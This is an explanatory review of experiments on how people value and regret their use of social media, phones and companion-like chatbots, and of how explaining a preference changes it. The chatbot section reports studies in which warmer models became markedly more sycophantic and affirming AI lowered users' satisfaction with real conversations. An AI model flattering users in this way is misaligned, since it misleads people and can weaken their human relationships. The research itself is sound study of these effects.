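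After the researchers weighted the 2,743 participants to resemble American Facebook users, the median valuation was $100 and the mean was $180. Almost all the offers were either $102 or nothing, assigned at random. Of the people who had asked for less than $102, the researchers paid 580 to deactivate their accounts and used the other 1,081 as a control group. The comparison therefore leaves out the 39% of participants who valued Facebook most. The researchers regularly checked profile pages and found the paid group's accounts inactive 90% of the time, compared with 2% for the control group.

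### Use and opinions afterwards

At the end of the four weeks, the control group planned to cut their Facebook use by 22% on average, and the paid group planned to cut theirs by a further 21%. About a month later, the paid group reported using the phone app 12 minutes a day less than the control group, who averaged 53. Many of these figures were participants' own estimates, though. Among iPhone users who copied the number from their phone's settings, the gap was only 8% and could have been due to chance.

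Account checks, which don't depend on anyone's memory, showed that 11% of the paid group were still off Facebook one week after the payments ended, compared with 3% of the control group. After nine weeks, the figures were 5% and 2.5%. Most people went back, but some told interviewers that they now used Facebook more deliberately, for example by removing the app from their phones or visiting only their groups.

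A month without Facebook changed the paid group's opinions of it in both directions. About 80% of them said the break had been good for them. Before the experiment, two-thirds of participants had agreed at least somewhat that people who spent less time on Facebook would soon realise they didn't miss it. After the month, the paid group agreed with this slightly less than the control group did. They were also more likely to say that Facebook helps people follow the news, and they wrote more about both its good and bad effects on their lives. These changes cancelled out in an overall index of opinions about Facebook, so a platform that tracked only such an index would miss them.

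A wish to please the researchers probably explains little of the effects. In each group, 35% of participants thought the study aimed to show that Facebook is bad for people, but the effects were similar among those who thought so and those who didn't.

### The fall in valuation

To find out whether the month off changed how much people valued Facebook, the researchers asked participants twice how much they would need to be paid to deactivate for the following four weeks, starting 8 November. Participants answered in October, just after learning whether they would be paid to deactivate for the first four weeks, and again in November, when those weeks were over. They knew each answer had a 50% chance of being the one that counted.

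When the paid group answered the October question, they already knew they were about to spend a month off Facebook. If they expected to care less about it afterwards, they could take that into account in their answer. Any later change in their price therefore reflects something they had not foreseen.

The paid group's valuation fell between October and November, while the control group's rose. Some participants wrote that they were less willing to be off Facebook over Thanksgiving, and the researchers suggest that they may not have foreseen this in October. To account for changes that would have happened without a break, the researchers subtracted the control group's rise from the paid group's change. They found that the month off lowered valuations by $14.36 (standard error $2.60, 95% confidence interval about $9 to $19). They counted any answer above $170 as $170 so that a few huge figures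 would not dominate. With a cap of $1,000, the reduction was $18.22 (standard error $7.73, 95% confidence interval roughly $3 to $33). Both reductions were about 14% of the paid group's October average.

Even this may overstate the fall, because of anchoring. Everyone in the paid group had asked for less than $102 to give up the first four weeks. After they saw the offer of $102, their average price for the next four weeks was $103, while the control group's average did not jump like this. Some people had a good reason to ask for more, since eight weeks away would take more arranging with friends and colleagues than four. But participants' comments suggested to the researchers that seeing the $102 offer had also raised their answers. If that effect faded by November, it explains some of the measured fall. The control group had seen an offer of $0, which could have lowered their October answers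 in the same way and made their later rise look larger.

People's valuations of Facebook are not firmly held, even though money seems more precise than a five-star scale. The researchers cite a survey by Sunstein in which the median person would pay $1 a month for Facebook but would want $59 to give it up. Prices in other studies have varied widely with the participants, the length of the break and whether people believed anyone would enforce it. People also assume their friends will stay on Facebook when they price it, and might ask for much less if everyone left together.

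Allcott and colleagues estimate by the usual method that four weeks of Facebook are worth $31 billion to its American users, and a 14% fall in that valuation would still leave nearly $27 billion. People said the break had done them good but still wanted a lot of money to extend it. The researchers think it is unclear which of these answers better measures people's welfare.

### Habit formation and projection bias

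Habit formation means that using something now makes a person want it more later. Projection bias is the tendency to judge future wants by present ones, as when a hungry shopper buys too much food for the week. Together they could explain why people who spent a month away from Facebook then valued it less than they had expected to.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, describe a habit as a stock that past use builds up:

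next stock = *ρ* × (*s* + *x*)

Here *s* is the current stock, *x* is current use, and *ρ* is the share that carries over to the next period. Suppose a woman has used Facebook for 60 minutes a day for years and *ρ* is 0.5. Her stock stays at 60, because 0.5 × (60 + 60) = 60. After a month without Facebook, her stock falls to 0.5 × (60 + 0) = 30.

Now suppose a month of Facebook is worth $40 to her, plus $1 for each unit of the stock. It is worth $100 today and will be worth $70 after a month off. What she says in October depends on how well she foresees this:

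stated value = *α* × $100 + (1 − *α*) × $70

The weight *α* measures her projection bias. If *α* is 0, she says $70 in October and again in November, so the researchers see no change even though her habit has weakened. If *α* is 1, she says $100 and later drops to $70. If *α* is 0.5, she says $85 and later drops to $70, a fall of $15, about the same as in the Facebook experiment. The researchers therefore can't tell from the size of the fall how strong the habit was, because people may have half foreseen the effect of a strong habit or entirely missed the effect of a weak one.

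They may also have learned that life without Facebook was better than they had thought, which would lower their valuation without any change in habit. Their later answer would then be better informed, as it was for the Beijing students. But if the woman's habit weakened, both figures are accurate, $100 for someone who uses Facebook daily and $70 for someone who has been away for a month. Her valuation will rise back towards $100 if she returns.

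The phone experiment in *Digital Addiction* gives clearer evidence of habit. In 2020, the researchers had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This gradual return is what one would expect if the habit were building up again.

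Participants foresaw most of this. Before the payments began, they predicted that they would cut their use by 52 minutes a day, and they later predicted correctly that some of the reduction would last. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance. Someone who takes her habits into account would have started cutting down at once, because weaker habits would make the money easier to earn, but participants cut their use by only 5 minutes a day in those weeks. That is 12% of the reduction that the researchers' model predicts for people without projection bias.

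A person can therefore describe her habits correctly when a researcher asks about them, but ignore them when she makes a decision. If this also happened in the Facebook experiment, participants might have predicted accurately in October that they would use Facebook less after the break, but still have set a price based on how much they wanted it that day. A platform would get different answers by asking users to predict their behaviour than by asking them to choose.

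### How much less people wish they used their phones

The phone experiment also compared people's actual phone use with what they said would have been ideal. At the start, 42% of participants said they had used their smartphones the right amount over the past three weeks, and 0.5% said too little. The rest said too much, and on average wished they had used them 34% less. People most wanted to cut down on Facebook, by 22% on average. They did not want to change how much they used email, news or maps, and wanted slightly more time for music and podcasts.

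People often say they want to do less of something without meaning it, so the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on their apps. The tool blocked an app once someone reached the limit, and in most cases they could not override it immediately. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78% of those with the tool were still using limits tight enough to restrict them at the end of the study. On average, they gave up $4.20 for three weeks of access to it. The tool reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This suggests that many people who said they wanted to use their phones less meant it.

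The researchers infer that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spent on these apps, or 48 minutes a day. They define these problems as using the apps more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance, which resembles the conflict between the impulsive and forward-looking selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The figure is higher than 22 minutes because an extra half hour today makes a person want more tomorrow, so giving in repeatedly has a larger effect than giving in once. This estimate depends on assumptions about how habits grow and fade, whereas the 22 minutes come directly from the experiment.

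Individuals also vary widely around the 48-minute average. In *Digital addiction*, a later summary of the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They caution that short-form video has spread widely since they collected the data. They also note that their surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and that the tool alone would probably have had less effect.

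### How researchers collect regret reports

Asking people how much less they would ideally have used their phones is close to asking what they regret, but it covers weeks of use rather than a particular video. A service can ask users what they regret right after a session, while they still remember what they watched, or survey them about the past day or week. Another method lets users report a video they regret watching whenever they choose.

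Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) is a large example of this last method. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, released a browser extension with a button for reporting regrettable YouTube videos. The extension also recorded how users had reached the reported video and how many videos they watched in total. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people installed it, and 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports from 91 countries.

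Of the reported videos, 71% had come from YouTube's recommendations. Mozilla presented this as evidence that the algorithm was to blame, but Tubefilter (2021), a news site about online video, relays an objection from the journalist Casey Newton. Recommendations account for most of what people watch on YouTube, so they would account for most regrets even if recommended videos were no worse than others. Mozilla itself cites a YouTube executive's estimate that recommendations drive at least 70% of viewing time. Taking the two percentages at face value, the rate of regret for recommended videos relative to all others would be

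(0.71 / 0.70) ÷ (0.29 / 0.30) ≈ 1.05

or about 5% higher. The comparison is rough because one percentage counts reports and the other counts time.

Mozilla's better evidence is that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. This comparison accounts for how many videos people reached each way, but it doesn't show that the recommended videos were worse. Someone who searches for a video has a good idea of what she will get and may feel responsible for choosing it, while someone who follows a recommendation can blame YouTube. When Mozilla knew what a volunteer had watched beforehand, the recommended video she reported was unrelated to it 43% of the time, so surprise may have contributed to some of the regret.

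The volunteers are also unusual, since they had installed a tool made for criticising YouTube. Fewer than one in 20 of them ever used it to report a video. Mozilla acknowledges that its findings may not apply to other users and that many things could affect whether someone sends a report. A person who reported nothing was therefore not necessarily content with what she watched.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, reached more ordinary users with two surveys of 6,644 and 3,864 people. They studied what they call tolerance, in which someone clicks on an item out of curiosity, realises she doesn't want it and carries on anyway. Respondents commonly recognised this experience and associated it with wasted time, frustration and less trust in the service. In data from shopping and short-video platforms, users who showed more signs of tolerance,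 such as watching videos only superficially, were less active.

The researchers then changed a video platform with millions of users so that it no longer treated such behaviour as ordinary interest. In randomised tests, this raised the share of users who came back the next day by up to 0.67%. The result suggests that some clicks are poor evidence of what people want. But as Zou and colleagues point out, people may also return out of habit, so the result doesn't show that users regretted less.

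### What moves a regret report

Neither Mozilla's study nor the surveys by Zou and colleagues randomly varied how much people had watched before asking what they regretted. Heavy users may report more regret because they watch more bad videos, because they are unhappy for other reasons, or because they tend to answer such questions critically. The phone experiment comes closer to a proper test because it randomly gave some people a reason to use six apps less, then asked everyone how much less they wished they had used their phones. It offers some evidence about the standard people use to judge their own behaviour.

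Three weeks of payments reduced the cut that people wished for by about 9 percentage points. Some reduction is to be expected, because they were now using their phones less. At the start, participants used their phones for 333 minutes a day and, on average, wished they had used them about 20% less, which implies an ideal of roughly 267 minutes. The payments brought use down by 56 minutes, to about 277. If people's ideal had stayed the same, they would have wished for a further cut of only about 4%, so the figure should have fallen by roughly 16 points instead of 9.

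One explanation is that their ideal also fell, to about 247 minutes, because using their phones less had come to seem normal. If so, a feed that gradually lengthened people's sessions might have the reverse effect, and two hours a day might stop seeming excessive. But people may answer such questions from a general sense that they use their phones too much, which depends only loosely on how many minutes they spend on them. The calculation also treats averages across many people as if they described one person, so it gives a reason to test the idea but doesn't establish it.

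More direct evidence comes from earlier in the experiment, when the researchers surveyed participants again three weeks after announcing the payments, just before the payments started. The people due to be paid had barely changed their use, but they now wished for a larger cut than the control group did and reported more signs of addiction. The researchers suggest that these people had hoped to cut down early and were reporting that they had failed. Payment was assigned at random, so the announcement probably caused the difference, but the researchers' explanation is a guess. If it is right, people can become less satisfied with the same amount of use because they have a new goal. A fall in regret could likewise mean that users have given up trying to cut down.

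Regret also depends on what a person thinks she would have done instead. An hour of clips may seem wasteful compared with sleep or a book, but not compared with an hour on another app. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, people in the paid group said they had spent more time with friends and family, watching television alone and on other offline activities. One wrote about returning to reading and playing the piano. The group also reported using other social media less.

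In a much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to stay off one of the two services for six weeks before the 2020 American election, while a control group stayed off for only the first week. They also tracked some participants' phone use. Facebook users spent 37 minutes a day less on Facebook, but only 9 minutes less on their phones overall. About three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook went to other apps, as did all of the time freed from Instagram.

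The two studies took place in different years, and the phone recordings covered only about a quarter of participants. Still, they raise the possibility that people who regret an evening on Facebook are comparing it with playing the piano, when they would more likely have watched YouTube. This is a conjecture, because the researchers didn't ask participants what they were comparing their use with. A survey could test it by first asking a random half of users what they would have done instead of a session, then asking all of them whether they regret it.

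The 2025 study is about mood and adds little on valuations. The researchers did ask recruits how much they would have to be paid to deactivate, and accepted those willing to do it for $25 a week. Six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations among 19,857 users. Among 15,585 Instagram users, the gain was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. These gains are small, so regret about time on the two services could be common even if the services make little difference to most users' mood.

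The regret people report could rise or fall with the time since the session. Someone who watches a disturbing video may report it at once but forget it by the weekend. Someone who stays up late may enjoy every clip and feel regret only the next morning, when she is tired. No result from Mozilla or the phone experiment shows which effect is larger.

Questions about other feelings provide some indirect evidence. In the 2018 experiment, people who had been off Facebook rated their happiness over the past four weeks 0.08 standard deviations higher. When the researchers texted them to ask how they felt at that moment, the differences were between 0.01 and 0.06 and could have been due to chance. People looking back may have included their opinion of the break in their answers. However, longer recall does not always exaggerate an effect. In the phone experiment, text messages about the past day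 and surveys about the past three weeks showed similarly small reductions in signs of addiction.

Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined so that volunteers could report any kind of bad experience. But its earlier campaign had collected stories of people whom YouTube had led to dangerous or bizarre videos, and these may have influenced what volunteers thought was worth reporting. Research assistants who examined a third of the reports estimated that about 12% of the reported videos should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended. Misinformation was the most common problem among these. The other 88% could include videos that volunteers regretted only because they were dull or wasted their time.

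A person can object to a video without regretting watching it, or regret spending a whole evening on videos that were all good. The first complaint calls for different videos and the second for shorter sessions, so a platform that records both as "regret" can't use the reports to decide what to change. Zou and colleagues avoided such labels and described concrete situations, such as speeding through a video, which makes it clearer what people are agreeing to. But neither they nor Mozilla compared different wordings, so it is unknown how much the word "regret" changes the answers.

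A platform could test whether a feed changes what people regret by randomly assigning users to longer or shorter sessions for a month, then asking all of them about the same imaginary evening, such as two hours of clips before bed. If users with longer sessions judged that evening more leniently, their standard would have changed. If they judged it as the others did but regretted more of their own evenings, the extra time would have been unwanted.

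## Four weeks of conversation with companion-like AI

Researchers in the Facebook experiment asked people to value the service before and after a break. Trials with AI chatbots have collected answers more often, sometimes after every conversation, so they show how ratings change from week to week. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two such trials with 3,534 British adults. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

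Researchers trained a steering vector, an adjustment to a language model's internal activity that makes its replies more or less companion-like. They applied it at five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. In the main trial, 2,028 people each signed up to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

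Warm versions, with a positive strength, produced jokes, expressions of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. Cool versions, with a negative strength, gave formal, impersonal replies. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or British policy.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking, which is how pleasant something is, and wanting, which is the desire to continue it or seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes more and more while enjoying each one less.

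Kirk and colleagues measured liking only by self-report. After each conversation, participants rated the AI on 100-point scales from "dislike" to "like" and from "boring" to "engaging", and separately rated how helpful it was. To measure wanting, the researchers asked every Friday how sad participants felt that the week's conversations were over. At the start and end of the month, they also asked how likely participants were to seek companionship from AI in future.

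The behavioural measure of wanting came at the end. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned participants nothing extra.

### Ratings from the first session to the twentieth

After the first conversation, people rated warm versions 11 points more engaging than cool ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of cool versions rose by 0.19. People found the two about equally helpful throughout.

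Kirk and colleagues attribute the fall to habituation, which laboratory studies have found with songs and pictures. But a change in people's standards could also explain why the ratings converged from both sides. Each participant talked with only one version, and may have compared it with other chatbots at first and with the previous day's conversation by the end. Warm replies would then stop seeming special and cool ones would stop seeming cold. The steady helpfulness ratings don't rule this out, because there was no gap in helpfulness to close. Asking everyone to rate the same sample conversation in the first and last weeks would help separate the two explanations.

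### Signs of continued wanting

Participants who used warm versions of the AI were about 6 points sadder at the end of each week than those who used cool versions. Sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with warmer ones (*p* = .045).

Most of this rise came in the last week, when the question asked on Friday was about the conversations ending for good rather than stopping for the weekend. People could have been sadder about a permanent ending without having grown more attached, so the rise is weaker evidence than it seems that wanting grew.

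The question about future companionship avoids this problem. At the end of the month, participants who used warm versions rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 5.8 points higher than those who used cool versions, after adjusting for their answers at the start. In the single-session trial, warmth made no reliable difference to participants' answers a month later.

The goodbyes are harder to interpret. 44% of participants chose to say goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the others (66 points compared with 36). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. Warm versions did not reliably get more goodbyes than cool ones on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some people may have said goodbye just to be polite.

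Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's answers changed. For 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness at parting rose, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency. Both rose for 45%, the most common result. These categories count any rise or fall, however small. Warm versions increased the share with the dependency pattern by about 4 percentage points compared with cool ones. The increase was about 9 points when the researchers compared warm, emotional conversations with cool, political ones.

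That pattern is not enough to diagnose attachment or addiction. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports that a review of 12 studies found that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but did not find enough evidence to call these bonds true attachment or behavioural addiction.

### Why the warmest version was not the favourite

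Liking and wanting both peaked at a moderate setting. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves of the form

*Y* = *a* + *b*₁*λ* + *b*₂*λ*² + *b*₃*λ*³

where *Y* is the rating and *λ* is the strength of the steering vector. For engagement, *b*₁ was positive and the other two coefficients were negative, so ratings rose as the AI became warmer and then fell when it became too warm. Of the five settings, +0.5 produced the highest engagement, the strongest attachment and the greatest interest in future companionship. The true peak could be anywhere near that value, since the researchers tested nothing between 0 and +0.5 or between +0.5 and +1.

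The researchers also scored the warmth of 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at a setting of 0.28, so commercial chatbots were already approaching the most appealing level of warmth.

The setting changed the model's sycophancy, or tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as its warmth. In tests over a slightly wider range, from −1.5 to +1.5, its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. Participants may have liked being agreed with as much as they liked the friendliness.

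### Health and beliefs after a month

Participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. Warm and cool versions led to the same emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 and could have been due to chance. People felt slightly better right after talking with a warm version, but this advantage shrank over the month.

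These results compare one kind of AI with another, so they don't show what would have happened without any AI. The single-session trial offers a rough comparison. People who discussed emotional matters with the AI for a month ended up no healthier emotionally than people who had talked with it once, but this is weak evidence because people weren't randomly assigned between the trials.

The month had a clearer effect on how people saw the AI. On a scale from tool (0) to friend (100), participants with warm versions rated theirs 14.5 points closer to friend, though the average participant still saw it as more of a tool. Those with warm versions also rated AI assistants in general 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI is actually conscious and has feelings. Most still believed AI is not conscious. A single session had no reliable effect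 on beliefs about whether AI is conscious.

People who see a chatbot as a friend may expect different things of it than people who see it as a tool, even when both answer the same question about how engaging it is. The difference on the tool-to-friend scale had appeared by the end of the first week and did not change reliably afterwards, so it can't easily explain why the engagement ratings converged later. But it does mean that even a first-week survey reaches people whose view of the product has already shifted.

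### What each question would favour

A developer choosing between warm and cool versions would favour the warm ones whether the choice was based on first-session ratings, last-session ratings or wishes for future companionship. But the first session would exaggerate their advantage in engagement, because that advantage fell by 62% over the month. At that pace, it would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions, though nobody knows whether the decline would have continued. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train models on preferences from single conversations.

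For the choice of topic, the questions do point in different directions.

| Measure, on a 100-point scale | Warm minus cool | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 | +2.6 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 | about −1.6 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 | −4.3 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

A developer who judged conversations by first-session engagement or by wishes for future companionship would encourage emotional ones. A developer who judged them by helpfulness would encourage political ones. Last-session engagement also favors political conversations, but only by a small margin (−1.6), which is calculated from the published starting gap and rate of change and could be due to chance.

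The wording of a question can have a similar effect. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people who compared chatbot answers to personal questions preferred the original model when asked only for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose a retrained model more often, though not reliably more than half the time.

### Choosing whom to confide in

Other trials asked people whether they would rather confide in an AI or a person. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 28-day trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could choose more than one option. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

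The change depended on what people talked about. Among people assigned to personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 32% to 43%. It rose from 25% to 34% among those who could talk about anything, and barely changed among those assigned to non-personal topics, from 20% to 19%. The personal group started more than 11 points above the non-personal group, a larger gap than random assignment would usually produce. The researchers adjusted for this gap, but they had also excluded or lost more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, which may have made the groups less comparable.

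In two shorter experiments by the same team, people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that contact with AI makes people more willing to choose it again, but contact with a human seems to have mattered more. The share preferring an AI hardly changed among people who talked with the AI, from about 68% before the conversation to 70.1% after it, while it fell from about 62% to 45.5% among those who talked with a stranger. The before-and-after comparison is approximate because the wording of the question changed slightly.

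*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the 28-day trial, examined emotional dependence on the chatbot rather than choice. After the researchers accounted for time spent, people with personal topics reported slightly less dependence than people who could talk about anything. Yet the share choosing AI for personal issues had risen at least as much in the personal group, so being more willing to confide in an AI is evidently not the same as depending on it.

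*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Three groups had 12 conversations per person about personal problems, with an AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one or a challenging one. A fourth group had no conversations. People with the affirming AI felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, while most other ratings stayed flat or fell slightly. In the British trial, feelings of being understood declined. The reason for the difference is unclear because the trials used different models, topics and questions, but ratings of a friendly AI evidently don't all fall with use.

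People with the affirming AI also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The AI's effortless agreement may have raised the standard by which they judged ordinary conversation. If so, exposure to one product can change how people rate something else, and a survey about the product alone would miss this effect.

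### Paid conversations and ordinary feeds

A conversation differs from a feed in ways that could affect both liking and wanting. A chatbot replies to what a person has just written, and people may miss it as they would a companion. They are probably less likely to feel sad about parting from a stream of videos. Participants in the British trial also had to stay with one version of the AI, while feed users see many creators and can skip what bores them.

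Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, and 91% of those who started reached the final session. Their attendance is therefore weak evidence of how much they wanted to continue. But payment made the ratings more informative, because people who had lost interest still gave them. On an ordinary service, such people tend to leave, and the average rating can hold steady or even rise because only those who still enjoy it remain.

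## What explaining and discussing a preference does to it

Services that want more than a quick rating can ask users to explain their answers or discuss them with others. In the headline experiments, typing out reasons seemed to weaken the effect of repetition, although the evidence was uncertain. But explaining a preference can change it, and people may later regret acting on the new one.

### Jams and posters

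*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, analysing reasons again led to choices that matched "expert opinion" less well, though here the term meant student evaluations of the courses.

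Someone who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't necessarily made a mistake, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, judged people's choices by how happy they were with them later. They showed each of 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, which had been popular in a pretest. The other three were humorous, such as one of a cat perched on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break", and had been much less popular.

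The researchers randomly chose about half the students to write down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. The researchers told the first group that nobody would collect their explanations, and the experimenter put the sheets in a waste bin, so students had little reason to write what they thought she wanted to read.

All the students then rated the posters from 1 to 9. As an apparent thank-you, each was left alone in the room to choose one she could take home. Another experimenter phoned weeks later, after an average of 25 days for most students, and asked each whether she still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much she liked it, and what price she would want for it.

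| | Control group | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of art posters | 7.05 | 6.05 |
| Average rating of humorous posters | 3.88 | 5.46 |
| Took an art poster home | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |
| Satisfaction some weeks later | +0.26 | −0.26 |

The satisfaction scores are averages of standardised answers, so 0 is the mean for all the students. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, although just before choosing they had rated the poster they picked at 8.4 on average, compared with 7.9 in the control group.

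The poster experiment involved few students, so although the two groups differed by 32 percentage points in how often they took an art poster, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 54 points. Wilson and his collaborators also ran all the experiments on jams, courses and posters, so a large replication by an independent team would be valuable. In another of their studies, people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. More practice at explaining therefore doesn't seem to solve the problem.

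### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Wilson and colleagues suggest that people often don't know exactly why they like something. When asked to explain, they give reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, and then adopt the attitude those reasons imply. A person who likes a Monet may struggle to describe its appeal but find it easy to say that a haystack is a boring subject.

The researchers describe this as a change in the weight people give to different qualities. In simplified form, a student's liking for a poster is

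*L* = *wh* + (1 − *w*)*e*

Here *h* is how much she likes the qualities that are hard to describe, *e* is how much she likes the ones that are easy to describe, and *w* is the weight she gives to *h*. Suppose the Monet has an *h* of 9 and an *e* of 5, while the cat poster has an *h* of 2 and an *e* of 8. If *w* is normally 0.7, she rates the Monet 7.8 and the cat 3.8. If writing down reasons lowers *w* to 0.25, the Monet falls to 6.0 and the cat rises to 6.5, so she takes the cat home. A few weeks later, she no longer thinks about reasons when she looks at the poster, so *w* returns to 0.7 and her rating of it falls back to 3.8.

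The students' written reasons fit this account. They gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and only 0.92 for disliking it, although the control group mostly disliked those posters. For the art posters, the figures were 1.59 and 1.20. An assistant scored how favourable each student's reasons were, and these scores had an average correlation of 0.93 with the student's own ratings of the five posters.

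The later satisfaction scores fit this explanation less well. If students were unhappy because they had picked the wrong kind of poster, those who gave reasons but still took an art poster should have been as satisfied as control students with an art poster. Their average was −0.10, compared with 0.23 for the control students. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the groups are small and depended on which poster students chose. But giving reasons may also have lowered satisfaction in another way, perhaps by leaving students with criticisms they remembered later.

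Giving reasons seems to change people's preferences less when they know the subject well. Among students who had taken few art courses, those who gave reasons rated the art posters 5.56 on average, compared with 7.39 in the control group. Among students who had taken more, the averages were 6.50 and 6.25. The contrast between the two kinds of student was only marginally reliable (*p* = .10 for the full pattern of ratings), but an earlier study of political attitudes found something similar. Wilson and colleagues think that knowledgeable people's reasons mostly support the same opinion, so it matters less which ones come to mind. If so, a user who explains her views is more likely to change her opinion of an unfamiliar genre than of a familiar one. Repeated exposure also seems to change liking most when the content is unfamiliar.

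Wilson and colleagues treat the students' original preference as the better guide because the students appeared to return to it. But Cutting's experiment with Impressionist paintings suggested that such a preference may come partly from repeated exposure. A preference can therefore be stable and still depend on exposure. A user who regrets a choice she reasoned her way into might be returning to her own taste, or to one she developed from what her feed repeatedly showed her.

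The researchers don't advise against introspection in general. They cite evidence that noticing how one feels about something, without explaining why, doesn't disrupt preferences in the same way. Explaining also does no harm when the reasons that come to mind agree with the original feeling, even if those reasons are wrong. For some things, such as a can opener, the plausible reasons for liking them are probably the real ones. A user can probably say why she wants subtitles or shorter videos, but she may find it much harder to say why a comedian makes her laugh.

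### Defending a choice one did not make

Explaining can also make people adopt a preference that someone else has attributed to them. In choice blindness, people fail to notice that they didn't get what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (*Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, 2013) showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, each pair for four seconds, and asked which face was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had picked it. For another three, the experimenter asked the same question but used a card trick to give them the other photograph.

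Participants noticed 11% of the swaps at once, and another 9% when they saw the face they had actually chosen. In interviews afterwards, they said that something had seemed odd about a further 13%. They missed the remaining two-thirds and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) tried a similar trick on supermarket shoppers. After shoppers had chosen between two jams or two teas, the researchers secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions, and reports that many people miss such changes even when researchers take account of attention, engagement and social pressure.

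To see whether defending a face made people like it more, Johansson and colleagues had the 40 participants choose from the same pairs again, without any swaps. People repeated their first choice 93% of the time if the researchers hadn't swapped it, and 57% if they had. When people had missed the swap, they repeated their first choice only 44% of the time, so more than half the time they picked the face they had originally rejected.

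Finally, participants rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. Without a swap, the faces they had first chosen scored an average of 1.2 points higher than the ones they had rejected, compared with only 0.2 points higher with a swap.

These results also help answer the old question of whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rate several paintings, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate them again. They tend to rate the chosen painting higher the second time. Chen and Risen pointed out that the choice may only reveal a slight preference that the first rating missed. When they had people give both ratings before choosing, the ratings of the painting people later chose and the one they rejected moved apart in the same way. Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly deciding which face a person would believe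 she had chosen.

People who defended a face also looked at it for longer, so the mere exposure effect might explain why they came to like it. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 20 people defended swapped faces and another 20 looked for ten seconds at a face they knew they had rejected. The first group later repeated 62% of their original choices and the second group 78%, a statistically reliable difference. Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure cannot be the mechanism.

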